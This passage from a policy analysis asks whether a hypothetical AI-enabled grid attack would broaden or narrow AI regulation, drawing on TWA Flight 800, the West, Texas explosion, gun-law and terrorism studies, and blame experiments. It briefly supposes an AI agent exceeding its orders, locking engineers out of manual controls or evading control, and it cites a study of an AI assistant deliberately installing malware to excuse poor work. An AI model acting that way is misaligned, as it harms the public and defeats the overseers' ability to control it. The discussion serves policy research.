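### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. The crew had reported no problem to air traffic control, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's accident summary, *Boeing 747-100*. People naturally suspected terrorism. A bomb had destroyed a Pan Am 747 over Lockerbie in 1988, the Atlanta Olympics were about to open, and the FBI soon found traces of explosives on the wreckage. Some witnesses had seen a streak of light, which suggested a missile.

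Eight days after the explosion, President Bill Clinton announced a commission on aviation safety and security, led by Vice President Al Gore. The commission published its first recommendations on 9 September, long before anyone knew why the aircraft had exploded. It wanted the government to buy machines that detect explosives in luggage, a suitable model of which the FAA had approved in 1994. It also called for a computer system that airlines would use to pick out passengers for closer checks, more bomb-sniffing dogs, and background checks on airport screeners. Congress added many of these ideas to an aviation bill it was already considering and paid for the machines.

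Investigators later rejected the bomb theory. The FBI closed its criminal investigation in November 1997 after finding no evidence of an attack. In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the tank between the wings. The NTSB couldn't establish what ignited the vapour, but thought the most likely source was a short circuit outside the tank. It also found that the streak of light was burning fuel from the crippled aircraft.

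The NTSB found that the aircraft's wiring was typical for its age and that the airline had maintained it according to accepted practice. The fault lay partly in an assumption that designers and regulators shared. They thought keeping sparks out of the tank was enough to prevent explosions, as Lopez reported for FlightGlobal, so they allowed equipment beneath it to heat the vapour. Investigators would find it similarly hard to assign blame if a misaligned AI system caused a disaster after passing every required test.

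Rules on fuel tanks came slowly. In 2001 the FAA told manufacturers to search their designs for possible ignition sources. In 2008 it required most large passenger jets to have equipment that makes the fuel vapour less flammable, usually by filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen-rich air. Military aircraft had used this technique for decades, but industry advisers had considered it too expensive for airliners until FAA engineers developed a simpler version. Airlines had to refit existing aircraft by the end of 2017, more than 21 years after the explosion.

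Meanwhile, the security measures stayed in place. Luggage bombs were a real danger, even though one hadn't destroyed this aircraft. The system for selecting passengers later flagged several of the September 11 hijackers, but the rules at the time required extra precautions only with their checked bags.

The Gore commission also looked beyond the suspected bombing that led to its creation. Its final report, in February 1997, set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years and asked the FAA to extend its programme on ageing aircraft from the airframe to other systems, including wiring. The NTSB later endorsed the resulting plan and called for rules to carry it out. The commission thus helped start work on the kind of fault that had probably caused the explosion.

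The commission could do this because its mandate covered safety as well as security. The commissioners also had a reason to think about accidents, whatever had happened to Flight 800, because a ValuJet airliner had crashed in Florida in May 1996 after a fire in its hold, killing 110 people.

Suppose investigators blame the grid attack on extremists, then discover two years later that the utility's own AI agent caused it by misreading a maintenance instruction. If lawmaking followed the same pattern as after TWA Flight 800, legislators would keep the laws they had already passed against hackers. Rules on loss of control would come later, from different officials, and would take longer to write.

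### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser distributor in the town of West, Texas, and ammonium nitrate in the building exploded. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and damaged more than 150 other buildings. A month later, officials ruled the cause of the fire undetermined. They couldn't exclude arson, so they kept a criminal investigation open, according to The Texas Tribune's *Cause of Explosion in West Ruled Undetermined* (2013).

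President Barack Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August. The review led to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017), a rule that strengthened the agency's programme for about 12,500 facilities, including refineries, water treatment works and cold stores. Companies would have to find the root cause of any serious release or near miss, and a reportable accident would also require an independently led audit. Paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers would have to study safer technologies, and these studies accounted for $70 million of the rule's estimated annual cost of $131 million. The rule also required companies to hold exercises with local emergency services and give the public more information.

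The rule was much broader than the explosion, but it missed part of the cause. The programme applies only to listed substances, and ammonium nitrate was not one of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, had asked the EPA in January 2016 to add it to the list. According to the Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019), the EPA left it out and planned no immediate action.

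In May 2016, two months after the EPA proposed these changes, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. It named no suspect and offered a reward of up to $50,000. *West Fertilizer Plant Explosion Was Intentional* (Silver, 2016) reports that Texas senator John Cornyn said it was one thing to think of the explosion as an accident and another to know that it might be an intentional crime.

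The ATF had concluded by elimination that the cause was arson. Its lead agent said that arson was the only hypothesis investigators couldn't rule out and that extensive tests had confirmed it (Reuters, *Investigators 2013 West Texas Fertilizer Plant Explosion Caused by Arson*). But Barab (2023) points out in *West Fertilizer* that the National Fire Protection Association's guide for investigators rejects the process of elimination as unscientific. Nobody had claimed the reward by the tenth anniversary of the explosion.

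Barab, a former senior official at the federal workplace safety regulator OSHA, also thinks that how the fire started mattered less than how the fertiliser was stored. Ammonium nitrate doesn't explode in a small fire. If the company had kept it in fireproof bins, away from contaminants and under sprinklers, a fire started by either a chewed wire or a petrol bomb might have damaged the building without causing a catastrophe.

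### How the EPA used the arson finding

When the EPA issued its final rule in January 2017, it mentioned the ATF's finding only in brackets after the number of deaths. A week later President Trump took office, and industry groups asked the agency to reconsider. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to reconsider a rule if someone raises an important objection that was impractical to raise during the comment period. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) says the agency granted the request partly because of the timing of the arson finding.

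The EPA then tried to postpone the whole 2017 rule until February 2019. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018, partly because the agency had relied on the arson finding without limiting the delay to the provisions that the finding clearly affected. Proof of arson might raise doubts about publishing a list of the chemicals at a site, for instance, but it is hard to see why it would affect audits after accidents.

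In December 2019 the agency repealed nearly all the new prevention requirements, including the outside audits, the root-cause investigations and the studies of safer technology. It gave three main reasons:

- The repeal would save companies about $88 million a year.
- Data from places with similar rules didn't show that requiring safer technology reduced accidents.
- The EPA should have coordinated its rules more closely with OSHA's.

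The EPA discussed the arson finding mainly in connection with security. It concluded that it had to balance the public's need for information against the risk of helping attackers, and it withdrew or narrowed several disclosure requirements. It kept most of the emergency response provisions and cited West as one of the incidents that had shown the need for them.

The EPA's public fact sheet, *RMP Reconsideration Final Rule* (2019), gave the crime more prominence. It listed the finding that West was arson "rather than being the result of an accident" among the agency's reasons, alongside cost and coordination with OSHA. Barab notes a CBS report that the ATF had given the administration a convenient excuse. The Federal Register supports that charge only in part. The finding helped reopen the rule and justified some secrecy, but the agency argued for the largest repeals on other grounds.

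In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, the EPA restored many of the 2017 requirements and added others, calling the result its most protective safety provisions (EPA, 2024). Most companies still had years to comply when the second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule. The EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed that February, would undo much of the 2024 rule and, by the agency's estimate, save companies at least $235 million a year. The EPA's reasons are duplication, cost and a lack of data, none of which depends on who started the Texas fire.

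In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane still expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Minovi (2026) compares the process to a "never-ending game of ping pong" in *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. The EPA had repealed the 2017 prevention duties before most companies had to meet them, then reopened the 2024 versions before most of them applied. More than 13 years after the explosion, few of the new federal duties to prevent accidents had taken effect.

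### How much ready proposals mattered

The rules with a proposal or a technology waiting for them arrived much faster than the others.

| Event and response | What existed beforehand | Time from public alarm to the law or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: drug amendments | Kefauver's bill | 3 months |
| Cambridge Analytica: privacy law | Mactaggart's initiative | 3 months |
| Flight 800: security measures | An approved scanner and a pending aviation bill | 3 months |
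| West: chemical accident rule | Campaigners' ideas, but no draft rule | 3 years and 9 months |
| Flight 800: less flammable fuel tanks | A military technique too costly for airliners | 12 years |

Readiness explains only part of the difference. The three fast responses were statutes, while the slow ones were agency rules, which need cost estimates and public comment. Fuel tanks also posed a difficult engineering problem. A law on alignment would face both obstacles, because it would need detailed agency rules and technical methods that are still unfinished.

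Kefauver and Mactaggart also benefited because their opponents had already fought them in public. Opponents had weakened Kefauver's bill a few weeks before the thalidomide story broke, and Facebook had paid to fight Mactaggart's initiative a month before its own scandal. Both events made this opposition embarrassing. After the grid attack, AI companies could avoid the same embarrassment by supporting strong measures against hackers while still opposing tests for loss of control. The attack would put more pressure on them if they had recently fought a bill that included both.

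### How much the official cause mattered

After investigators decided that Flight 800 was an accident, regulators added safety rules and kept the security measures. Removing safety rules became easier after investigators decided that the fire in West was a crime, but the ATF's announcement of that finding may have changed the legal route more than the result. The two cases therefore don't establish that blaming an attacker relieves companies of their duties. The administration behind the 2019 repeal wanted to cut regulation anyway, and the 2026 proposal would make many of the same cuts without relying on the arson finding.

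The cases better support a different point, that some rules are useful whichever account is true. Fireproof storage protects a town from both arsonists and bad wiring. Similarly, manual controls that an AI agent can't override would help engineers restore power whether the agent had locked them out on extremists' instructions or unprompted. Legislators could require such controls before an inquiry finished, and wouldn't have to repeal the requirement if its conclusions changed.

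These four cases, like the attacks that produced narrow rules, can't show how often such outcomes occur. Existing proposals sometimes fail even after a disaster. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, the Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers in spring 2013, although such proposals had existed for years.

The four cases are also all American, and we can't know whether Kefauver's bill would have recovered in 1962 without thalidomide. Only Cambridge Analytica involved deliberate misuse followed by a much broader law. That scandal coincided with a well-funded initiative and a new European regulation, so we can't tell whether California would have acted if any one of the three had been missing.

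## Statistical studies of disasters and policy change

Few people write histories of disasters that changed nothing, so famous cases like those in the last two sections make policy change look more common than it is. Suppose that of 100 disasters, ten lead to broad laws, ten to narrow laws and 80 to no law. A historian who studies only the 20 laws will think the next disaster has a 50% chance of broadening policy and a 50% chance of narrowing it, when there is an 80% chance that it will do neither. If historians also find broad laws more interesting, and write about all ten but only two of the narrow ones, broadening will seem five times as common as narrowing.

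Some events disappear earlier, because journalists never cover them. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) point out in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* that the political scandals people know about are only some of those that could have broken out. An AI-assisted attack could similarly be missing from later lists if it happened in a busy news week or if nobody noticed the AI.

Researchers can reduce selection bias by choosing events with a fixed rule, such as four or more deaths, before they look at what governments did.

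### What witnesses told Congress

In *After Disaster*, Birkland used counts of congressional attention and testimony to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, attention to a disaster depends on news coverage, the damage and deaths, the scope of the disaster, how many groups speak up, and their attitudes to existing policy. These factors explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, and attitudes to policy mattered more for earthquakes. Birkland's explanation is that earthquakes involve more politics and have an organised professional community, which hurricanes lacked.

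In the testimony, witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mainly about disaster relief. When they weren't discussing a particular event, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked mostly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal research and safety programme. The seismologists' advantage may therefore have come less from the weeks after an earthquake than from having a permanent programme that Congress had to discuss even in quiet years. Similarly, alignment researchers might get little time at the first hearings on a grid attack, but more at later hearings if a federal alignment programme already existed.

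Oil spills and nuclear accidents also differed in how visible their damage was. Everyone could see the damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less tangible effects and less concrete legislative results. A blackout that kills thousands would resemble the oil spill, whereas a model that deceives its developer without hurting anyone would be more like Three Mile Island. But the two fields also differed in how divided people already were, and a comparison of four fields in one country can't separate the effect of that division from the effect of visible damage.

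### Natural hazards in 85 countries

The largest study of the question found no link between disasters and better policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) used government reports made under a United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk. Between 2007 and 2015, officials graded their own country's progress on 22 tasks from 1 to 5. For each of 85 countries, the researchers subtracted the average grade for 2007–2011 from the average for 2011–2015.

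They then compared this change with the natural hazards each country had suffered in 2007–2011, counting events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. To measure how bad the period was by each country's own standards, they divided its recent figures by its long-run average, using a database of 10,976 events since 1970.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually bad disasters didn't report more than the others. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Controlling for national income, starting grades and the type of hazard made no real difference.

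Countries varied widely around the average. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses far above their long-run averages. Chile's grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement, while Japan's didn't change, even though the period included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, so an unchanged grade doesn't mean the government did nothing.

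Self-grading could also hide reform. After a flood, officials may realize that their warning system was worse than they thought and lower their grade even while they are improving it. Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the grades are subjective but note that governments gained no money by inflating them. The study also covers only national policy, and an event could enter the database with as few as ten deaths. It is good evidence that a typical series of bad disasters doesn't reliably improve policy, but weaker evidence about the effects of an attack that shocks a whole country.

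Countries with unusually large economic losses from disasters reported less progress on research, innovation and education, whichever baseline period the researchers used. They also reported more progress on preparedness, but only with some baselines. If the pattern is real, costly disasters may lead governments to prioritise preparing for the next emergency over research, which would be bad for AI alignment.

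### Mass shootings and state gun laws

Gun violence is a closer parallel, because in a mass shooting a person deliberately misuses a tool that many other people own and value. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019; journal version 2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people, including at least three who were not relatives or romantic partners of the killer, and excluded shootings connected to gang violence or other crime. They also collected 20,409 gun bills and the 3,199 that became law.

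One study compared changes in a state's gun legislation after a shooting with changes in other states over the same period. This comparison removes national trends, so it also removes any effect that a famous shooting had on the whole country at once.

A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The effects differed by the party that controlled the legislature:

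| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws that loosen gun restrictions | 115% more | A fall, not statistically significant |
| Laws that tighten gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

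The Republican results make sense if legislators believed that armed citizens stop killers. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state let teachers carry guns in class, and a Republican legislator said that this "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Democrats generally saw the same shootings as a reason to restrict guns. The parties still disagreed about the problem after the shootings, and where the shootings measurably changed the direction of the law, they moved it in the direction the party in power already favoured.

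A misuse attack could work the same way. Legislators who see AI mainly as a defence would vote for more of it, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts, while those who already distrusted AI would try to limit it.

Only half of this pattern shows up in the laws, however. Democratic legislatures didn't pass significantly more restrictions, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Luca and colleagues suggest that organisation may be part of the reason, since gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin later told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control advocates had become better organised and, unlike earlier campaigners, would have specific policies ready. If so, a study of more recent years might find a different result.

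In a typical state, the 115% increase in laws loosening gun restrictions probably meant about one extra law, or less. States passed about 2.6 gun laws each per year, and the researchers could classify only 37% of them as tightening or loosening restrictions. Many laws were left out because the people who read the summaries agreed with each other only 52% of the time.

Shootings that killed ten or more people were also an exception, because legislatures under both parties passed more laws tightening gun control after them. This result could easily be chance, since it rests on only 11 cases, each covering one state in one year. But it leaves open the possibility that a very deadly event overrides party positions, and the grid attack would be far deadlier than any of these shootings.

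Newer work finds even less movement among individual politicians. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) used votes on gun bills to place 264 California legislators on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores meant more support for gun control. After a mass shooting in a legislator's district, the score changed by an average of −0.023, with a margin of error of about ±0.13. The paper also found no average effect across six states, including California, with 28 shootings and 1,864 legislators. Legislators didn't write or co-sponsor more gun bills either.

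Yet in interviews, most California legislators whose districts had suffered shootings said they had responded, by introducing bills or voting differently. This is a reason to be cautious about politicians' memoirs and interviews, which many histories of famous disasters rely on.

The two gun studies don't necessarily conflict. Luca and colleagues compared states, while Chen and Kappelman compared legislators near a shooting with their colleagues elsewhere. If a shooting moved an entire legislature, Chen and Kappelman's comparison would not detect the effect, because both groups would have moved. They also found significant effects in both directions after particular shootings, which can cancel out in an average.

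One Republican interviewee complained that Democrats had used a shooting as a "Trojan horse" for laws that would have done nothing to prevent it. Advocates who tried to add provisions on loss of control of AI to a law on hackers would likely face the same accusation.

### Terrorism and data breaches

Shor's *Constructing a Global Counterterrorist Legislation Database* lists 1,131 laws against terrorism from 219 countries and territories, most passed after the Second World War. The number of new laws peaked after the September 11 attacks, when the UN Security Council also told every member state to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes. Over the longer run, the number of laws didn't rise and fall with the number of attacks.

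Governments may have copied each other's counterterrorism laws. *Why do They Legislate?* (Shor, 2017) analysed 145 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found most support for explanations in which laws spread between countries that are close geographically or culturally. *Legislative Responses to Terrorism* (Pokalova, 2015) found that before September 11, countries with more terrorist organisations on their territory were more likely to pass new laws. Afterwards, the best predictors were having earlier counterterrorism laws and taking part in the US-led War on Terror.

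Other studies found that the attacks themselves play a larger role. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) covered 79 countries and found that more terrorist incidents made a state of emergency more likely. Their *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025) again concluded that attacks drive governments' responses. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things. A government usually declares an emergency because of something that has happened at home, but it can copy a foreign statute at any time.

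If laws on AI attacks spread as Shor describes, the first country attacked would greatly influence how other countries' policies frame AI risk. Its legislature might define the problem as hostile use of AI, and governments that had never suffered an attack could adopt the same definition.

Data breaches would be a useful comparison because they involve technology companies and outside attackers, but the available research examines the effects of breach laws rather than what led states to pass them. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their data has been exposed. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* finds no systematic evidence that those laws reduced breaches. It would be hard to establish whether a large breach made a state more likely to pass such a law, because a breach at a national company affects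 customers in every state and leaves no unaffected group for comparison. An attack using a popular AI model would create the same difficulty.

### Counting the dangers a law covers

Nearly all these studies measure how much governments did, or whether they made rules stricter or looser. Few measure whether policy came to cover more kinds of danger.

*Legislative Response to International Terrorism* (Epifanio 2011) records which of 30 kinds of regulation, such as powers to intercept communications, each of 20 Western democracies adopted from 2001 to 2008. It shows that researchers can sort laws by content across many countries. But all 30 kinds were meant to stop terrorists, so researchers can't use the dataset to tell whether governments neglected floods or epidemics during those years.

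*Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (Bolleyer, 2019) examined legal changes in five Western countries over the decades before and after the attacks. Legal constraints on civil liberties generally grew, though the extent varied by country and type of restriction. The concern was that laws against terrorists would also restrict charities and other lawful groups. Such laws affect more people, which is different from addressing more dangers. A law against AI-assisted hacking that also hindered safety researchers would be broader only in whom it affected.

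To measure broadening, researchers would have to divide laws into provisions and record which danger each addresses. The table shows this for an invented law passed after the grid attack.

| Provision | Danger addressed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prison sentences for AI-assisted hacking | Misuse | Stronger |
| Developers must test whether a model can attack a power grid | Misuse | Stronger |
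| Utilities must keep manual controls that no AI agent can override | Misuse and loss of control | Stronger |
| The government's testing centre may study only hostile uses of AI | Loss of control | Weaker |

A simple count would record one new AI law. The finer coding shows that protection against misuse grew in three ways, while policy on loss of control gained one safeguard and lost another. Coders would still have to judge how much each provision matters, because a binding duty and a request for a study shouldn't count equally.

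Two people should code each provision without knowing when it was written or which event preceded it. Luca and colleagues took similar precautions, but their coders' agreement was low, which suggests the categories would need testing on a small sample first. Researchers should also include agency mandates, budgets and failed bills. They should start with a list of attacks instead of a list of laws, so that the sample includes attacks that led to no response.

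Finding a comparison group would be harder, because other countries would react to the attack too. Researchers could partly solve this by following bills that were pending when the attack happened. If a bill required tests for whether AI systems try to evade control, they could check whether the final version kept that requirement. Amendments made after the attack would be better evidence of its effect than differences between two separate bills, although legislators might have changed the text anyway.

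Researchers could try the method on guns without waiting for an AI disaster. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of US gun deaths between 1989 and 2014, while suicides make up about 56%. Suicide is thus a much larger danger from the same tool, and it involves no attacker. Researchers could recode the 20,409 bills to see whether shootings led states to do more about gun suicide, for example through rules on safe storage, or whether bills on suicide became less common relative to bills aimed at attackers.

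## Experiments on blame and on the spread of worry

Experiments can help show what people think went wrong in a disaster, while records of laws and votes mostly show what governments did afterward. Researchers give randomly assigned groups slightly different stories and compare their answers, so any difference between the groups comes from the stories or from chance.

The argument that a misuse disaster would broaden policy depends on fear of one AI system spreading to others. There is good evidence that it does, at least when the AI itself is at fault. But there is also good evidence that people treat a deliberate human act as the main cause of a harm and give less weight to whatever made it possible, which supports the view that policy would narrow.

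### From one AI to others

In 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate disabled residents' home care allowances, and one woman's fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 people a news article about the case. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others read that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm (or another person) doing the same job in Kentucky would get the calculations wrong.

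The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. This is a modest gap, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by how much individual answers vary) of 0.36. If we picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The gap was almost the same in a representative sample of 300 Americans and among 202 people with technical backgrounds, who read about similar failures.

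Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They attribute their findings to people thinking that algorithms are all much alike. In one study, participants rated the similarity of government algorithms at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing the same work. Participants who scored well on a quiz about AI generalised just as much as those who scored badly.

The effect is also easy to remove. When the researchers added that states used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the gap between algorithm and person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. After the grid attack, an AI company could similarly argue that the attackers had used a competitor's model with much weaker safeguards.

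Human oversight removed the effect too. Participants who had read about a failed algorithm in Michigan expected fewer mistakes from an algorithm in Ohio if a person would make the final decision. But the experiment put the human in charge of the Ohio system, not the one that had failed, so it doesn't test whether people would generalise from an AI system under an attacker's control.

An AI that misbehaves on purpose is closer to the worry about misalignment. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had Americans read about an office assistant that was either an AI or a human. In some versions, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In others, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did the work.

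In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal, a name chosen because it sounded neither very human nor very robotic. Participants rated how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had told them not to. Those who had read about the bad AI rated AIs in general at 3.61 out of 7, compared with 2.51 among those who had read about the harmless AI. Reading about a bad human barely changed the ratings of humans in general (4.15 compared with 4.05).

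However, the double standard is narrower than it sounds. In the first experiment, which compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, one bad member damaged each group's reputation to a similar extent. So people do generalise about humans when the category is small. Even in the second experiment, participants thought humans in general were more likely to behave immorally than AIs in general.

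There are other reasons for caution. Manoli and colleagues excluded roughly a fifth of the people they recruited, many of whom couldn't correctly say whether the assistant was an AI or a human. They also tested only one office story and asked about it immediately, so nobody knows whether the suspicion would last a month.

The bigger difficulty for our question is that the AI in these studies made the mistake or chose to do harm. In the simplest version of the grid attack, the agent works well and does what the extremists ask. People who learn about it may conclude that other models would obey attackers too. Their fear would then extend to many AI systems, but it would still be about misuse rather than misalignment. Legislators could respond by extending customer checks to every AI company. The studies are better evidence about the version in which the agent exceeds its orders, because that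 agent does something wrong on its own.

### Deliberate acts and what enabled them

Almost any harm has many necessary conditions. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped cigarette, but people don't usually call the oxygen the cause. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to work out how people choose among such conditions, because judges often claim to decide questions of causation by common sense. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) describes two principles that Hart and Honoré identified. People pick out as causes departures from the normal course of events and free, deliberate human acts.

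In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to die, a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought people would call the second person the cause, but would trace the fire to the cigarette if a light breeze had revived the flames instead. When the psychologist John McClure and colleagues later tested versions of this story, participants gave more causal importance to a person who fanned the flames than to the wind. In law, a free and deliberate act like the second person's can end the first person's liability.

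After the grid attack, the AI developer would want the public to blame it less than the extremists. If the attack were a fire, the extremists would be the people who poured the petrol, and the developer would want to be seen as the person with the cigarette or, better still, as the supplier of oxygen.

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, studied the same tendency using sequences of events that ended badly. Participants rated how much each event caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved, and they rated intentional acts higher on both. People also tend to see later events as more causal than earlier ones. Both tendencies help the developer, which trained its model long before the attack and didn't intend it.

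Whether someone caused or enabled a harm also affects how severely people want them punished. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2007) reports three experiments in which people judged short descriptions of wrongful outcomes. Participants held the person who caused the harm more responsible than the person who enabled it, and favoured longer prison sentences and larger fines for the person who caused it.

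But in the grid attack, the extremists would give the instructions and the AI agent would carry them out, so the deliberate human act would come early in the chain. The nearest human case is a contract killing. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 British participants about Adam, who instructed Ben to attack a woman named Veronica, who died from her injuries. Participants rated both men from 0 to 100.

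| | Adam, who gave the instructions | Ben, who carried them out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for causing the death | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| Blame | 83.4 | 91.0 |
| Punishment deserved | 79.9 | 87.7 |

Ben received the most blame in these ratings, but an AI agent in his place probably would not, because Ben could have refused and a court can put him in prison. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) is perhaps a better guide to whom people would blame. In its oil-spill experiment, participants held the company that made the decisions about a faulty rig more responsible than the company that installed it.

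Experiments with AI have mostly had similar results when there is a human or a company to blame. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants read about risky decisions by a person, a corporation or an AI. When harm resulted, participants blamed the AI least. Manoli and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them. In studies of self-driving cars, however, people have blamed the car more than they would blame a human driver for a similar crash. Those crashes involve no attacker, so the studies are more relevant to accidents than to misuse.

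Few experiments have tested how people divide blame among an AI system's user, its developer and the system itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants gave the developer a strong causal role. This suggests that people may put less blame on a company that made an attack possible, but not excuse it.

The contract killing supports that reading. Adam was a step removed from the death, but participants still gave him at least 75 out of 100 on every measure. Frosch and colleagues also found that total blame grew as more people were involved, so people can blame the extremists more without blaming the developer less. Legislators are more constrained than participants who can assign as much blame as they like, because they may have time to pass only one bill.

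In a further experiment, Cheung and colleagues varied whether Adam and Ben each wanted Veronica to die. Participants judged Adam less harshly if he hadn't wanted her to die, whatever Ben intended. If people reasoned the same way about an AI agent that exceeded its orders, extremists who had asked it only for a one-evening blackout in one city would get less of the blame for deaths elsewhere. That is somewhat at odds with the felony murder rule, which would hold them fully responsible. The experiment doesn't show who, if anyone, would get more blame instead, though it could be the developer or the utility.

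Hart and Honoré's other principle, abnormality, is more useful to advocates of broadening. Summers describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about the pens on a university receptionist's desk. Administrative assistants and professors both usually take them, but only the assistants have permission. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and none are left when the receptionist needs to write down an important message. Although both had taken a pen, participants agreed that the professor, who had broken a rule, had caused the problem (2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3) and disagreed that the assistant had (−1.2).

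People also treat a failure to act as a cause if someone was supposed to act. A developer that skipped a legally required test would therefore look much more like a cause of the blackout than one that never had to run it. So safety rules passed before a disaster could help broaden policy afterwards, even if the developer ignored them, because investigators could point to a broken rule. But the rule would have to cover control of the model, not just customer checks.

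What counts as abnormal can also change. Hart and Honoré noted that people might well call oxygen the cause of a fire in a laboratory that was supposed to keep oxygen out. If someone carried out an attack with the first AI agent able to shut down a power grid, the agent would stand out. If the same attack happened a few years later, when every utility and criminal group used similar agents, people might pay the agent no more attention than they now pay to the internet connection behind an ordinary hack.

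### Whether one worry pushes out another

Critics often argue that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none.

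Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

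The result is some evidence that people can worry about several AI risks at once, but the experiment did not test the effect a misuse disaster might have. Hoes and Gilardi asked whether a speculative danger takes attention from present ones, whereas the grid attack is a present danger that might take attention from a speculative one. A few headlines are also a much weaker stimulus than nine days without heating.

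The experiment included part of the reverse test, because one group read about immediate harms and every group rated existential risks. The article's regression results focus on the existential headlines, but the data are public, so another researcher could easily check the reverse effect. That check would still concern harms such as bias and job losses, which are very different from a mass killing.

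According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about one threat falls when another becomes more pressing. Researchers have studied this effect in a real catastrophe, COVID-19, which was a good test because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about.

For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the world and 33% chose COVID-19, although Britain was still under fairly strict lockdown.

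Yet people talked about climate change much less. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% in the following months. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. An earlier poster by Sisco and colleagues reported that pattern for terrorism too. They suggest that attention may be finite even if worry isn't.

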